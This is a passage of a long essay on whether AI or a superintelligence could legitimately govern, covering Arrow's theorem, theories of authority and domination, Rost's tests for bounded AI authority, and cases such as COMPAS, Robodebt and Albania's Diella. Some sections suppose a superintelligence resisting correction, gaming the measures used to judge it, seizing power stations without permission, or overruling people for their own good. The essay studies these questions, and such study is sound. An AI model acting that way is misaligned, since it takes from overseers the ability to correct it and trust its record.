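Ana and Chloe prefer fuel to wheat, so fuel beats wheat by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer wheat to the fishery, so wheat beats the fishery. But Ben and Chloe prefer the fishery to fuel. Whatever the region chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

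Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If the region first votes between fuel and wheat, fuel wins and then loses to the fishery. If it first votes between wheat and the fishery, wheat wins and then loses to fuel. A machine that reported "what the majority wants" would have to make a similar choice, and the voters might never notice.

Such cycles may be uncommon. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. If the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, cycles can't arise and the middle voter's favourite wins. A choice between a low, medium and high carbon tax might meet both conditions. But the options in many public choices, including the one between fuel, wheat and fish, don't lie along a line.

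### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a finite group of at least two people ranks three or more options, and a rule turns their rankings into a single ranking for the group. The group's ranking may contain ties but no cycles. Arrow wanted the rule to meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
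- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order for any two options depends only on how people order those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences between options always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four.

The third condition is the hardest to understand, and *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) illustrates it with an example. Seven voters rank candidates *a*, *b* and *c*. Four of them rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*; two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*; and one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. If the candidate with the most first places wins, the winner is *a*. If the same votes are counted with the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, *b* beats *a* by nine points to eight.

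Suppose the two voters who ranked *b* first move *a* above *c*, but still below *b*. Nobody has changed how they rank *a* against *b*, but *a* gains two points and wins the Borda count by ten to nine. The group's choice between *a* and *b* has changed because two voters changed how they rank *a* against *c*, which Arrow's third condition forbids.

More computing power can't get round the theorem, because there is no rule of this kind to find, just as there is no largest whole number. The theorem applies equally to parliaments and referendums, so it isn't a reason to prefer human government to a machine. It does undermine one argument for the machine, that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover the single correct way to combine everyone's rankings.

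### What richer information could change

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A ranking doesn't distinguish between someone who slightly prefers wheat to fuel and someone who will starve without it. If the machine also knew how strongly people felt, it could escape the theorem. Suppose it gives each option a score out of ten for each voter:

| | Fuel | Wheat | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
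| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 21 | 12 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle is gone and wheat wins easily. Ana likes wheat almost as much as her favourite, which her ranking couldn't show.

A superintelligence might be very good at finding such scores. People who know the scores will decide the result have an incentive to exaggerate. For example, Chloe might claim that wheat is worth nothing to her. A machine that could infer people's feelings from their behaviour, or even from their brains, wouldn't have to rely on what they say.

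Adding the scores also assumes that ten points mean the same for everyone. If Chloe's family lives off the fishery, perhaps her scores should count three times as much. The totals would then be 19 for fuel, 25 for wheat and 32 for the fishery, so the fishery would win. Better brain science might show that Chloe would suffer more than Ben, but it couldn't show how far a large loss to one person should outweigh smaller gains to others. Two people can agree on every measurement and still choose differently if one cares most about the worst off and the other cares about the total.

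Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's plan for an AI to act on what humanity would want if it were better informed. The plan doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because it uses how strongly people want things as well as how they rank them, and it doesn't have to rank every option.

Knowing more would probably remove some conflicts. If Ana learned that fuel crops would poison the river, she might join Chloe in defending the fishery. But the three might learn everything and still have equally strong preferences that form a cycle. Leaving the question open wouldn't help much then, because the land would stay as it was, which is what anyone who liked the existing arrangement wanted. The proposal works best where people would agree after reflection, which makes it least useful for the disputes that make people wish for an impartial judge.

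Its designers would also have to decide how much agreement is enough and how much a strong wish should outweigh a muddled one. Yudkowsky hoped that the machine could revise such rules according to people's extrapolated wishes. But it would first need some method of combining wishes to find out which method people would prefer.

### Predicting a vote and holding one

Several existing programs are designed to work out what a group wants. Revel and Pénigaud, a computer scientist and a political theorist, examine the assumptions behind them. Some of these programs look for "bridging" statements, which people who usually disagree both support. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. If the parties are the same size, the first has 45% support and the second 32.5%. A bridging program would still choose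 the second, because at least 30% of each party supports it, whereas only 10% of Republicans support the first. That may be a sensible way to find common ground, but it is very different from majority rule.

These programs also predict opinions that people haven't given. The platform Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, asks each participant to vote on only some of the statements and predicts the other votes with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%. That accuracy can be enough to identify the majority view, but not if the program misjudges one side much more often than the other. Suppose 550 people out of 1,000 favour a plan and the rest oppose it. A program mistakes 30% of the supporters for opponents and 10% of the opponents for supporters. It classifies 790 people correctly, or 79%, but it counts only 430 supporters and reports that most people oppose the plan.

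Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no finished collective will for a machine to read. This matters more than their argument about models' mistakes, because better models will make fewer of them. Different ways of counting give different results. People's opinions also depend on how someone asks the question. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public vote makes them answer for their choices, and neither reveals their "real" preference. People can also change their minds when they hear other people's reasons, so even a perfect forecast of today's opinions could be a poor guide to what they would decide after a month of argument.

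This argument goes a little too far if it means that nobody can ever be wrong about what a group wants. If all three voters preferred wheat to fuel, a machine that chose fuel on their behalf would have made a mistake. But the argument is convincing for divided groups, where the procedure helps create the result.

A machine could try to predict the month of argument as well. Even if it got everyone's final vote right, Revel and Pénigaud would oppose replacing the election with it. Voters choose how to fill in their ballots, and each can see that every ballot counts once. A language model that infers their wishes may give some people's words more weight than others', and nobody can easily check whether it does. Election rules are public and a rival party can demand a recount, even though many voters don't understand how their country turns votes into seats.

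They would instead use AI to help people understand one another, with a language model that asks people to explain and reconsider their opinions, then summarises where the group agrees and where it can't. Citizens could reject the summary or change their minds after reading it. They could do neither if the machine's prediction were binding. Ben might read that the machine had correctly predicted his vote for wheat, then think about Chloe's family and decide to support the fishery, but the region would already have planted the wheat.

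## Whether rule by a superior intelligence could be legitimate

Even if the machine was right about the wheat, and Ben would have agreed had he known as much as it did, he could still ask why it should decide for him. A legitimate ruler has a right to make binding decisions, and making good ones may not be enough to earn that right. An invading army doesn't become a country's rightful government by running the country well. To separate this question from the earlier ones, this section assumes that engineers have solved alignment and that the machine is competent and well-meaning.

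### What makes the expert the boss

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff uses "epistocracy" to mean rule by the people who know best. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critical article, sets out an influential argument for it. The argument is that political questions have true answers, that only a small elite knows them, and that people with that knowledge should rule. Many democrats reply that there are no true answers, or that ordinary people know them as well as anyone. The second reply would be hard to defend if the ruler were a superintelligence.

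The philosopher David Estlund accepts in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he argues that this doesn't entitle them to force anyone to obey. He calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". In Cato Unbound's *expert/boss fallacy* (2006), he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Jason Brennan gives an example on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016). His sister-in-law is a dietitian and knows better than he does what he should eat, but she has no right to put him on a diet.

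Unlike a diet, which mainly concerns the person who eats it, emissions affect everyone, so somebody has to make a binding decision about them, and a majority that imposes a carbon tax is also bossing people. The economist Bryan Caplan pressed this objection, and in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) he found "because I know best" a better justification than "because there are more of us". Estlund granted in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses can be legitimate, but he thinks expertise justifies authority only if people with any reasonable point of view could accept the claim to expertise. Caplan thought this came close to a circular defence of democracy.

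Caplan has a point, because Estlund has to decide which points of view are reasonable. But the test doesn't automatically exclude machines. Hardly anyone doubts that a chess engine finds better moves than a grandmaster, and a superintelligence might win the same acceptance on technical questions. Winning acceptance would be harder on a question like how many homes to demolish for a faster commute, because reasonable people disagree about what would make an answer correct.

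Brennan agrees that expertise alone confers no authority, and he bases his case for epistocracy on his competence principle. This avoids the fallacy of inferring authority from expertise, but a parliament that governed competently with a superintelligence's advice would also satisfy the principle.

### Reasons that citizens can follow

The political philosopher John Rawls held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Anyone defending a use of power therefore has to give "public reasons", which every citizen can assess. Suppose a government closes the shops on Sundays. If its reason is that scripture commands a day of rest, citizens of another faith have no way to weigh it. They can weigh the claim that shop workers need a day off with their families, even if they reject it.

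A superintelligence might fail this test without hiding anything. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes two obstacles to assessing its reasons. Reasoning is *opaque* if people can't inspect it, because they lack the tools to interpret the machine or because a company keeps its method secret, as in the American sentencing case *State v. Loomis*. It is *incomprehensible* if people can see every step and still can't follow it. Research may remove opacity but not incomprehensibility. A determined reader can follow even a 200-page legal judgment, because the judge's mind works much like the reader's.

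Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, since a machine that used only reasoning people could follow would lose its advantage over them. This does not seem to follow, because finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A machine might search billions of possible treaties by methods nobody understands and then propose one whose gains and losses for each state a clerk could add up. Other policies can't be checked this way. For example, nobody can tell from reading a 50-year plan for the economy whether it will work. How far a superintelligence fails Rawls's test would therefore depend on what it was deciding.

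### Rule by guardians

The idea that a specially qualified elite should rule goes back to Plato. The political scientist Robert Dahl called it "guardianship", and his *Democracy and its critics* (1989) gives one chapter to the case for it and another to the case against. In an essay adapted from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, Dahl says guardians would have to know what the public good is, know how to bring it about, and have the virtue to pursue it. An engineer can estimate how many missiles would survive a surprise attack, but that estimate doesn't settle whether a government may threaten to destroy a city.

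Dahl thought that no group of people had ever shown these qualities and that the demands were practically impossible to meet. According to Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, Dahl also argued that an elite that knew the moral truth might not act on it unless the people controlled it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects these arguments and replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

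A competent, well-meaning superintelligence would escape much of this critique, because it would know how to achieve its aims and would reliably pursue them. But someone would still have to certify that this machine is the one qualified to rule. If the people can do that, and can later withdraw the certification, they are employing the machine as an official rather than submitting to it as a guardian.

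Moral knowledge is also harder to assume than practical knowledge. Bartlett (2016), in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people are unfit to govern a world of nearly 200 countries because they can hold only about seven items in mind at once, defend their own group's interests, and often let emotion overrule judgement. The United States requires a test to drive a school bus but not to become president. These are fair complaints about human ability, but Bartlett deliberately leaves aside the debate over what good government is. A machine would need an answer to that question before its better memory could help it govern well.

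### The kind master

Estlund, Rawls and Dahl ask what could give a ruler the right to rule. The philosopher Philip Pettit asks how a ruler's power affects everyone else, even if the ruler never uses it. He revived a Roman idea of freedom as the opposite of slavery. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that a slave is still a slave however much latitude his master gives him, because the master could change his mind.

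Pettit calls this condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it without regard to the interests or opinions of the people affected. In this view, a tax isn't domination if citizens can effectively challenge it when it goes against their interests.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this definition to a superintelligence. He takes his theme from Marvin Minsky's remark that computers in control might, with luck, decide to keep people as pets. His argument has five steps:

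1. People should want to be free.
2. They are free only if nothing dominates them.
3. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in their choices.
4. Its power would be arbitrary, because it could defeat any attempt to make it respect their interests.
5. So it would dominate them, and they should not want it to exist.

None of these steps depends on what the machine wants, so the argument holds even if the machine is benevolent. A dictator who interferes only for people's own good is still a dictator. Sparrow compares the machine's subjects to employees whose boss can make their lives difficult on a whim. Even when the boss is in a good mood, they spend their time guessing what the boss would like. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, and nobody could do that with a machine that held their lives in its power.

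Sparrow considers a machine that asks people what they want, listens to their debates and then carries out their decision. He sees some merit in this, since people would still choose the goals. But he says power must be "hostage to reason", so that a government that fails to persuade its citizens has to give way. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. It would therefore listen to them only for as long as it chose to.

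The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. That step is plausible for a singleton with its own police and power stations, but much less plausible for a superintelligent adviser that a minister can switch off. If researchers learned to build reliably corrigible machines, the argument would no longer be convincing even against some systems that act rather than only advise.

### A machine that could never want to harm people

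Sparrow argues that even if a superintelligence never wanted to act against human interests, people would remain at its mercy because it could do so if it wanted to. He admits that this stretches ordinary ideas of freedom and possibility to their limits. He accepts that people would stay free if the machine's design made it impossible for it to want this. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with fixed desires would count as a genuine agent.

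Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that a being can be unable to want certain things and still be an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents. A machine could presumably have similar limits and still be intelligent.

Sparrow's other, more serious worry is that a machine with fixed desires also has a fixed idea of what people's interests are. If engineers had built one in 1850 to serve human interests as they understood them, it might still be keeping women out of universities. Its makers could avoid this by letting people revise its goals. People would then have real control over it, which answers Sparrow, but only because the machine would no longer make the final decisions. Whoever was allowed to revise its goals might then dominate everyone else.

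Luck also objects that Sparrow's reasoning would apply to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people couldn't overthrow God either, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Some people do hope so (the philosopher Thomas Nagel has said he does), but many would rather give up one of the argument's premises.

Luck would give up the first claim, that people should want to be completely free. If humanity became rich and decadent with a superintelligence's help and decided to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts, a machine that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen. Luck thinks a machine that stepped in would be better, even though it would dominate people. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with such a machine interfering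 when, and only when, interference is right. Luck compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents need some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of more important things, such as intimacy.

The story shows that freedom from domination isn't worth preserving whatever the consequences. Sparrow more or less accepts this, saying there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But readers of the story are told that the machine is right. The people in it would see only a machine overruling them, and they would see the same thing if it had made a terrible mistake. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and grants that a child's immaturity can justify control that would be wrong over an adult.

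### The masters people already have

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that technology companies already dominate their users through the algorithms that choose advertisements and posts. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he has almost no control over. The same companies can influence elections, and national governments struggle to hold them to account.

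Hamilton summarises an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated government could reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm has no will to impose, that it leaves officials less discretion, and that hunger or a bad mood doesn't make its judgments harsher. But they say citizens must have equal influence over whoever runs the algorithm, because otherwise it may simply transmit its makers' will.

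Their argument works best for a simple program that applies a published rule, such as a fixed income limit for a benefit, because a claimant then no longer has to please a clerk. A superintelligence that judged each case on its merits would have more discretion than any clerk, so it would not offer that advantage, whether or not it has a will in the philosophical sense.

Domination also comes in degrees, so a single machine that restrained landlords, employers and police officers might leave a poor tenant freer overall. This is probably the best republican argument for a machine ruler. But a tenant can sometimes move to another landlord, and voters can replace a government that fails to control the police, whereas nobody could move away from a singleton. Existing domination is also at least as good a reason to give people more control over companies and officials as it is to put a machine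 above everyone.

### Authority that depends on results

Some philosophers hold that a government is legitimate if it produces just outcomes. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government. It offers a reply to Estlund's objection that expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. On this view, the machine has that right because people are better off when it rules.

Joseph Raz's more limited theory ties authority to the reasons people already have. Suppose a captain wants to bring her ship safely into an unfamiliar harbour. She would succeed 95 times in 100 using her own charts and 999 times in 1,000 following the local pilot's orders. The pilot has authority over her steering because obeying him helps her do what she already had reason to do. She doesn't need to understand his reasoning. His authority covers only the steering, and Raz also made an exception for matters where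 deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry.

Raz's theory makes a good case for a machine's authority when people share an aim, like stopping an epidemic. The case is weaker when Ben wants wheat and Chloe wants the fishery, because an order that helps Ben act on his reasons may make it harder for Chloe to act on hers.

Both theories rely on a track record that somebody other than the ruler has to judge. The captain can compare the pilot's wrecks with those of ships that came in without a pilot. A country has no such comparison. If unemployment falls from 6% to 4% under the machine, people can't tell whether it would have stayed at 6% or fallen to 3% without it. Rost adds that a superintelligence could anticipate the measures people use to judge it and influence them. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflect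 what people value. If people have to ask the machine whether it is governing well, its results no longer give them an independent reason to obey.

A trial could solve part of this problem. A government could pick 50 of its 100 health districts at random and let the machine set their budgets, while officials set the rest. Independent statisticians would then compare death rates. Nobody would have to understand the machine's reasoning, and if the machine did much better than the officials, Raz's theory would support giving it more authority over health budgets. This works only while people choose the districts, count the deaths and can end the trial, so it could not be used to check a singleton that governed everybody, because there would be no other districts to compare.

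### Rost's test case

The ruler that Rost examines is much more modest than a singleton. "Bounded superintelligent authority" has to meet five conditions:

- An AI far more capable than any person or human institution, across many areas of government, has a defined role in a system with several levels of government.
- A constitution limits it to a particular job, such as checking that states keep a treaty.
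- National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything else.
- Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or abolish it.
- Its authority lapses unless people renew it at regular intervals.

Rost also assumes that the machine sincerely tries to do its job. In the earlier example of the ten states, it could measure emissions and set the fines, but it would have no authority over schools. After a period such as five years, the states would vote on whether to keep it.

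Rost, who heads an organisation that studies how people might govern advanced AI, then applies six tests. Failing any one of them makes an arrangement inadequate, though Rost admits that existing institutions don't pass them all perfectly.

| Test | What it requires | Problem for the machine | What a solution would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the grounds for its power | They may be unable to follow its reasons | New political theory |
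| Accountability | It explains itself and faces penalties for failure | Overseers can't judge its explanations | Mainly technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It may be able to resist | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can effectively challenge it | Its superior ability gives it power they can't control | New political theory |
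| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | It does nearly everything better, so its job keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Government survives if it breaks down | Everyone depends on a single system | Better institutions |

Rost calls the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural, meaning they come from the arrangement itself and would persist however engineers built the machine.

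The machine's job could grow step by step. If it runs the emissions treaty well, legislatures may vote to let it set energy prices too. In a blackout it may take control of power stations without permission, and grateful politicians may approve this afterwards. It could also claim a say over housing because housing affects emissions. Each step might be sensible and even democratic, but the states could end up with far less self-government than they meant to keep.

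Existing safeguards against this kind of growth are weak. In the European Union, national parliaments holding a third of the allotted votes can show a "yellow card", which forces the European Commission to reconsider a proposal. Twelve parliaments did this in 2012 over a regulation on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew the regulation, but attributed this to a lack of support among governments. Rost thinks that independent reviewers with the power to enforce the machine's limits might do better, and that several superintelligences checking one another would make a breakdown less dangerous. The second idea would work only if the machines had different faults, and copies of one foundation model would probably have the same ones.

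Rost takes an example of corrigibility from ancient Rome, where the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and promptly resigned. But Cincinnatus was one man among people who could shame or punish him. A superintelligence might also decide that accepting correction was worthwhile because it preserved people's trust. Pettit would object that people would then depend on it not changing its mind.

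### Why the checks fail together

Rost's most original argument concerns whether central banks are a precedent for handing power to a clever machine. Elected politicians in many countries let unelected experts set interest rates, and citizens generally accept this, but politicians still oversee the bank. The bank publishes minutes of its meetings, its governor answers questions from legislators, and politicians eventually choose the governor's successor. Even if the minutes are vague, legislators can ask why inflation is at 6% when the target is 2%, and they can appoint somebody else if the governor's answers are evasive.

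All of these checks on a superintelligence depend on whether the overseers can judge its performance. If they can't, they learn little from the minutes, can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and don't know when to replace the system. Suppose each check misses a serious mistake one time in ten. All three would miss the same mistake only once in 1,000 times if they failed independently, but once in ten if they always failed together for the same reason.

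According to Rost, legitimacy and non-domination both depend on people's ability to understand how they are ruled, because they can't assess reasons or challenge decisions that they can't understand. Political theorists have always assumed that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds. Rawls never had to say what a public reason would be without that assumption, nor Pettit what an effective challenge would be, so Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination need new theory.

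Rost considers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Central banks, for example, largely pass the test for accountability. This shows that the tests aren't useless, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Rost defines a "radical" gap in ability as one so large that overseers can't judge the machine well enough for the usual checks to work. It follows almost by definition that the checks fail. How large the gap would be in practice remains uncertain. For a narrow job with countable results, such as measuring emissions, people might be able to check a superintelligence's work with their own satellites.

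### The perfect politician

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman tests common defences of democracy against a series of artificial politicians. A chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. Alisa wouldn't have taken bribes, but answering voters' questions is a small part of a politician's job, which also involves negotiating compromises and managing staff. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving every citizen a personal bot that learns their opinions and bargains over laws with everyone else's bots. Lechterman objects that citizens need to argue with one another to find out what they really think.

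Lechterman's hardest case is the "algocrat", a machine that has read everything people have digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice. Some people value democracy for its results, such as peace and respect for human rights. Lechterman says that if an algocrat reliably produced better results, these people would have to regard handing it power as a moral obligation.

Others value democracy because it treats people as equals, whereas a king or a dictator ranks above his subjects. Lechterman thinks this defence may fail too, because the algocrat wouldn't be a member of society who enjoyed status and privileges, and all citizens would be equally powerless. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose challenge Pettit discusses, thinks the evil to worry about is subordination to other people, and on that view a machine might be less objectionable than a human dictator. But somebody would have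 to maintain the algocrat and decide when to update it, and those engineers could easily become a new ruling class.

The remaining consideration is the value of making one's own laws. People might feel like strangers in a society a machine had designed for them, even if they had no complaint about any particular law. Lechterman doesn't know how much weight this deserves, and suspects that many people would give up making their own laws for a large reduction in injustice. A single voter among 50 million already has very little influence, but voters together can remove a government, and under an algocrat they would lose that power too.

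### Who answers for the decision

At a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told researchers that machines are tools rather than persons (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people "to confront a faceless entity" (translation from Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). The Future of Life Institute helped to organise the meeting.

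Suppose a machine wrongly orders a family out of their home. If the law treats the machine as a person, the family may have to sue a machine that owns nothing, while its makers and the officials who installed it say the decision wasn't theirs. A lawyer could answer that companies are legal persons too, and that legislators could require the machine to carry insurance. The family might then get their money, but no one would have to justify the decision to them unless the law also kept a human responsible.

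Pope Leo XIV said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must never be delegated and must remain under human control that is "effective, informed and responsible". This control requires more than a signature, since the analysts who followed an AI agent's coin flip could have given one too. If Rost is right about incomprehensible reasoning, people couldn't meet the Pope's condition with a superintelligence unless they could check its decisions in some other way.

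The condition could do serious harm. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison three defendants in every hundred and a machine would wrongly imprison only one. Keeping the decision with judges would then send two more innocent people to prison for every hundred defendants. Judges could avoid some of these mistakes by asking for the machine's advice, but if they always followed it, the machine would in effect be deciding. The Pope accepts such harm for the sake of human dignity, because he fears that a person on a list of suspects is reduced to a piece of data. Someone who judges courts only by how many innocent people they imprison will find this reason hard to accept.

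The Pope called the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent problem, because people already know many of the right principles. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his call for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". He wanted people to be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI and to get a remedy for any harm. The family that lost its home could then appeal to somebody, provided that person could overrule the machine.

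## What has happened when public decisions were handed to machines

No superintelligence has governed anything, so the evidence comes from much weaker systems. Some governments have let simple programs influence or make decisions about people's freedom and money. Albania has named a general-purpose system a minister but lets it decide very little. Researchers have used language models to mediate between citizens and to lead imaginary countries through a crisis.

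### A risk score in court

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a report with scores from COMPAS, a narrow program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales, which run from one to ten.

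The report included a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender went to prison. The judge cited them anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision. He appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. His expert witness pointed out that the judge didn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

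On appeal, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores if other factors independently support the decision. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), judges should also explain that the score is only one of many factors. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law scholar Christopher Slobogin doubted that such instructions would change much, because a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

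COMPAS formally only advises judges, but a judge who can't examine how it reached its result can only decide how far to trust it. The judge may also be wrong about what he would have decided without it, like the analysts who thought their recommendations were their own after a coin flip had determined most of the analysis.

The scores also describe groups. If 60 in every 100 people with a record like Loomis's reoffend, the program gives all 100 the same high score, including the 40 who don't. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people recruited online who read a short description of each defendant. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

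A superintelligence would presumably predict better, so judges would find it even harder to overrule. But better predictions wouldn't settle whether a court should punish someone more severely because similar people go on to commit crimes.

### Robodebt

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme resembled the imaginary welfare program that demands money back before an official looks at the case, and it also relied on tax records. According to Services Australia, the agency that ran it, an unexplained difference between those records and the income a person had reported could lead to a debt calculated from averaged income.

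Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings while she is claiming. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the program spreads evenly over 26 fortnights. It therefore counts A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work, and the agency tells her to repay benefits she was entitled to. Averaging is accurate only for people whose income hardly changes, and many people claim benefits because their income has changed.

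Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year by hand, but the automated scheme was soon opening about 20,000 a week. It also went back to the 2010–11 financial year and left people to prove that the calculation was wrong, so someone who had thrown away six-year-old payslips could end up with a debt they did not owe.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, estimates that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or about A$2,000 each. A later statement by the Prime Minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

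The mistake took years to correct. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the pilot to April 2015. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reported that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and that the government and the victims settled for A$1.2 billion in 2020. In September 2025, more than ten years after the pilot, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

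The program did its arithmetic correctly, but people had chosen the wrong calculation. The royal commission found that officials had set aside doubts about its legality. Because the government expected to save billions of dollars, a warning against averaging from a more intelligent program might have had no more effect than the lawyers' warnings did.

Australians needed independent courts and nearly five years to stop a program whose fault anyone could demonstrate with a few payslips. Advocates of a single superintelligence can fairly say that it would never make such a crude mistake, but it might make a subtler one, which could be harder to prove and to stop.

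A narrow tool with authority can do enormous harm if nobody checks its error rate. Robodebt was about as narrow as software gets, so preferring narrow tools, as Relins and Birks do, wouldn't have ruled it out. Officials could easily have measured its error rate by checking a few hundred debts by hand.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is making this kind of check with an AI that prescribes medicine. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets a system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how doctors will supervise it:

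| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every prescription afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The first 100 cases should expose common mistakes. If doctors find no errors in them, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. After 500 cases without an error, they can be equally confident that it is below 0.6%. But a mistake that happens once in 1,000 prescriptions would have about a 60% chance of not appearing in the first 500.

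Utah can accept this gap because the AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Acne is also a much easier problem than the hospital cases on which MAI-DxO outperformed physicians. The same approach could work for other frequent decisions that resemble one another and do little harm when wrong. It offers little help with rare decisions such as whether to start a war.

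### Albania's AI minister

Albania promised a much bigger transfer of authority. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama unveiled Diella as minister for artificial intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement, according to the European Union's security research institute (EUISS, 2025). Diella began that January as a chatbot and appears as an animated woman in traditional Albanian dress. Firstpost reports that Rama said ministries would hand over responsibility for awarding public contracts to the AI step by step, leaving less room for favouritism.

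More than a year later, there is no sign that Diella has awarded a contract. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a November 2026 statement from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, Rama says officials are ready to start building the new procurement system. The statement also promises that decision-making "will remain human". Under the plan, Diella will collect companies' details from more than 40 public registers and oversee work such as writing specifications and evaluating bids. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

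Rama has meanwhile announced a second AI system, "Gjoni". *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni* (2026) reports that it will join Diella and handle a series of procurements, but according to the government's timetable, the new system it would work in is not yet in place. Other governments have also kept AI in an advisory role. The United Arab Emirates, for example, announced in 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet.

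Albania seems to have made some of its progress against corruption without an AI minister. By Rama's figures, the share of procurement procedures in which officials negotiated directly, without open competition, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He has an obvious interest in presenting a good record, but if the figures are right, ordinary legal and administrative reform caused most of that fall before Diella could decide anything.

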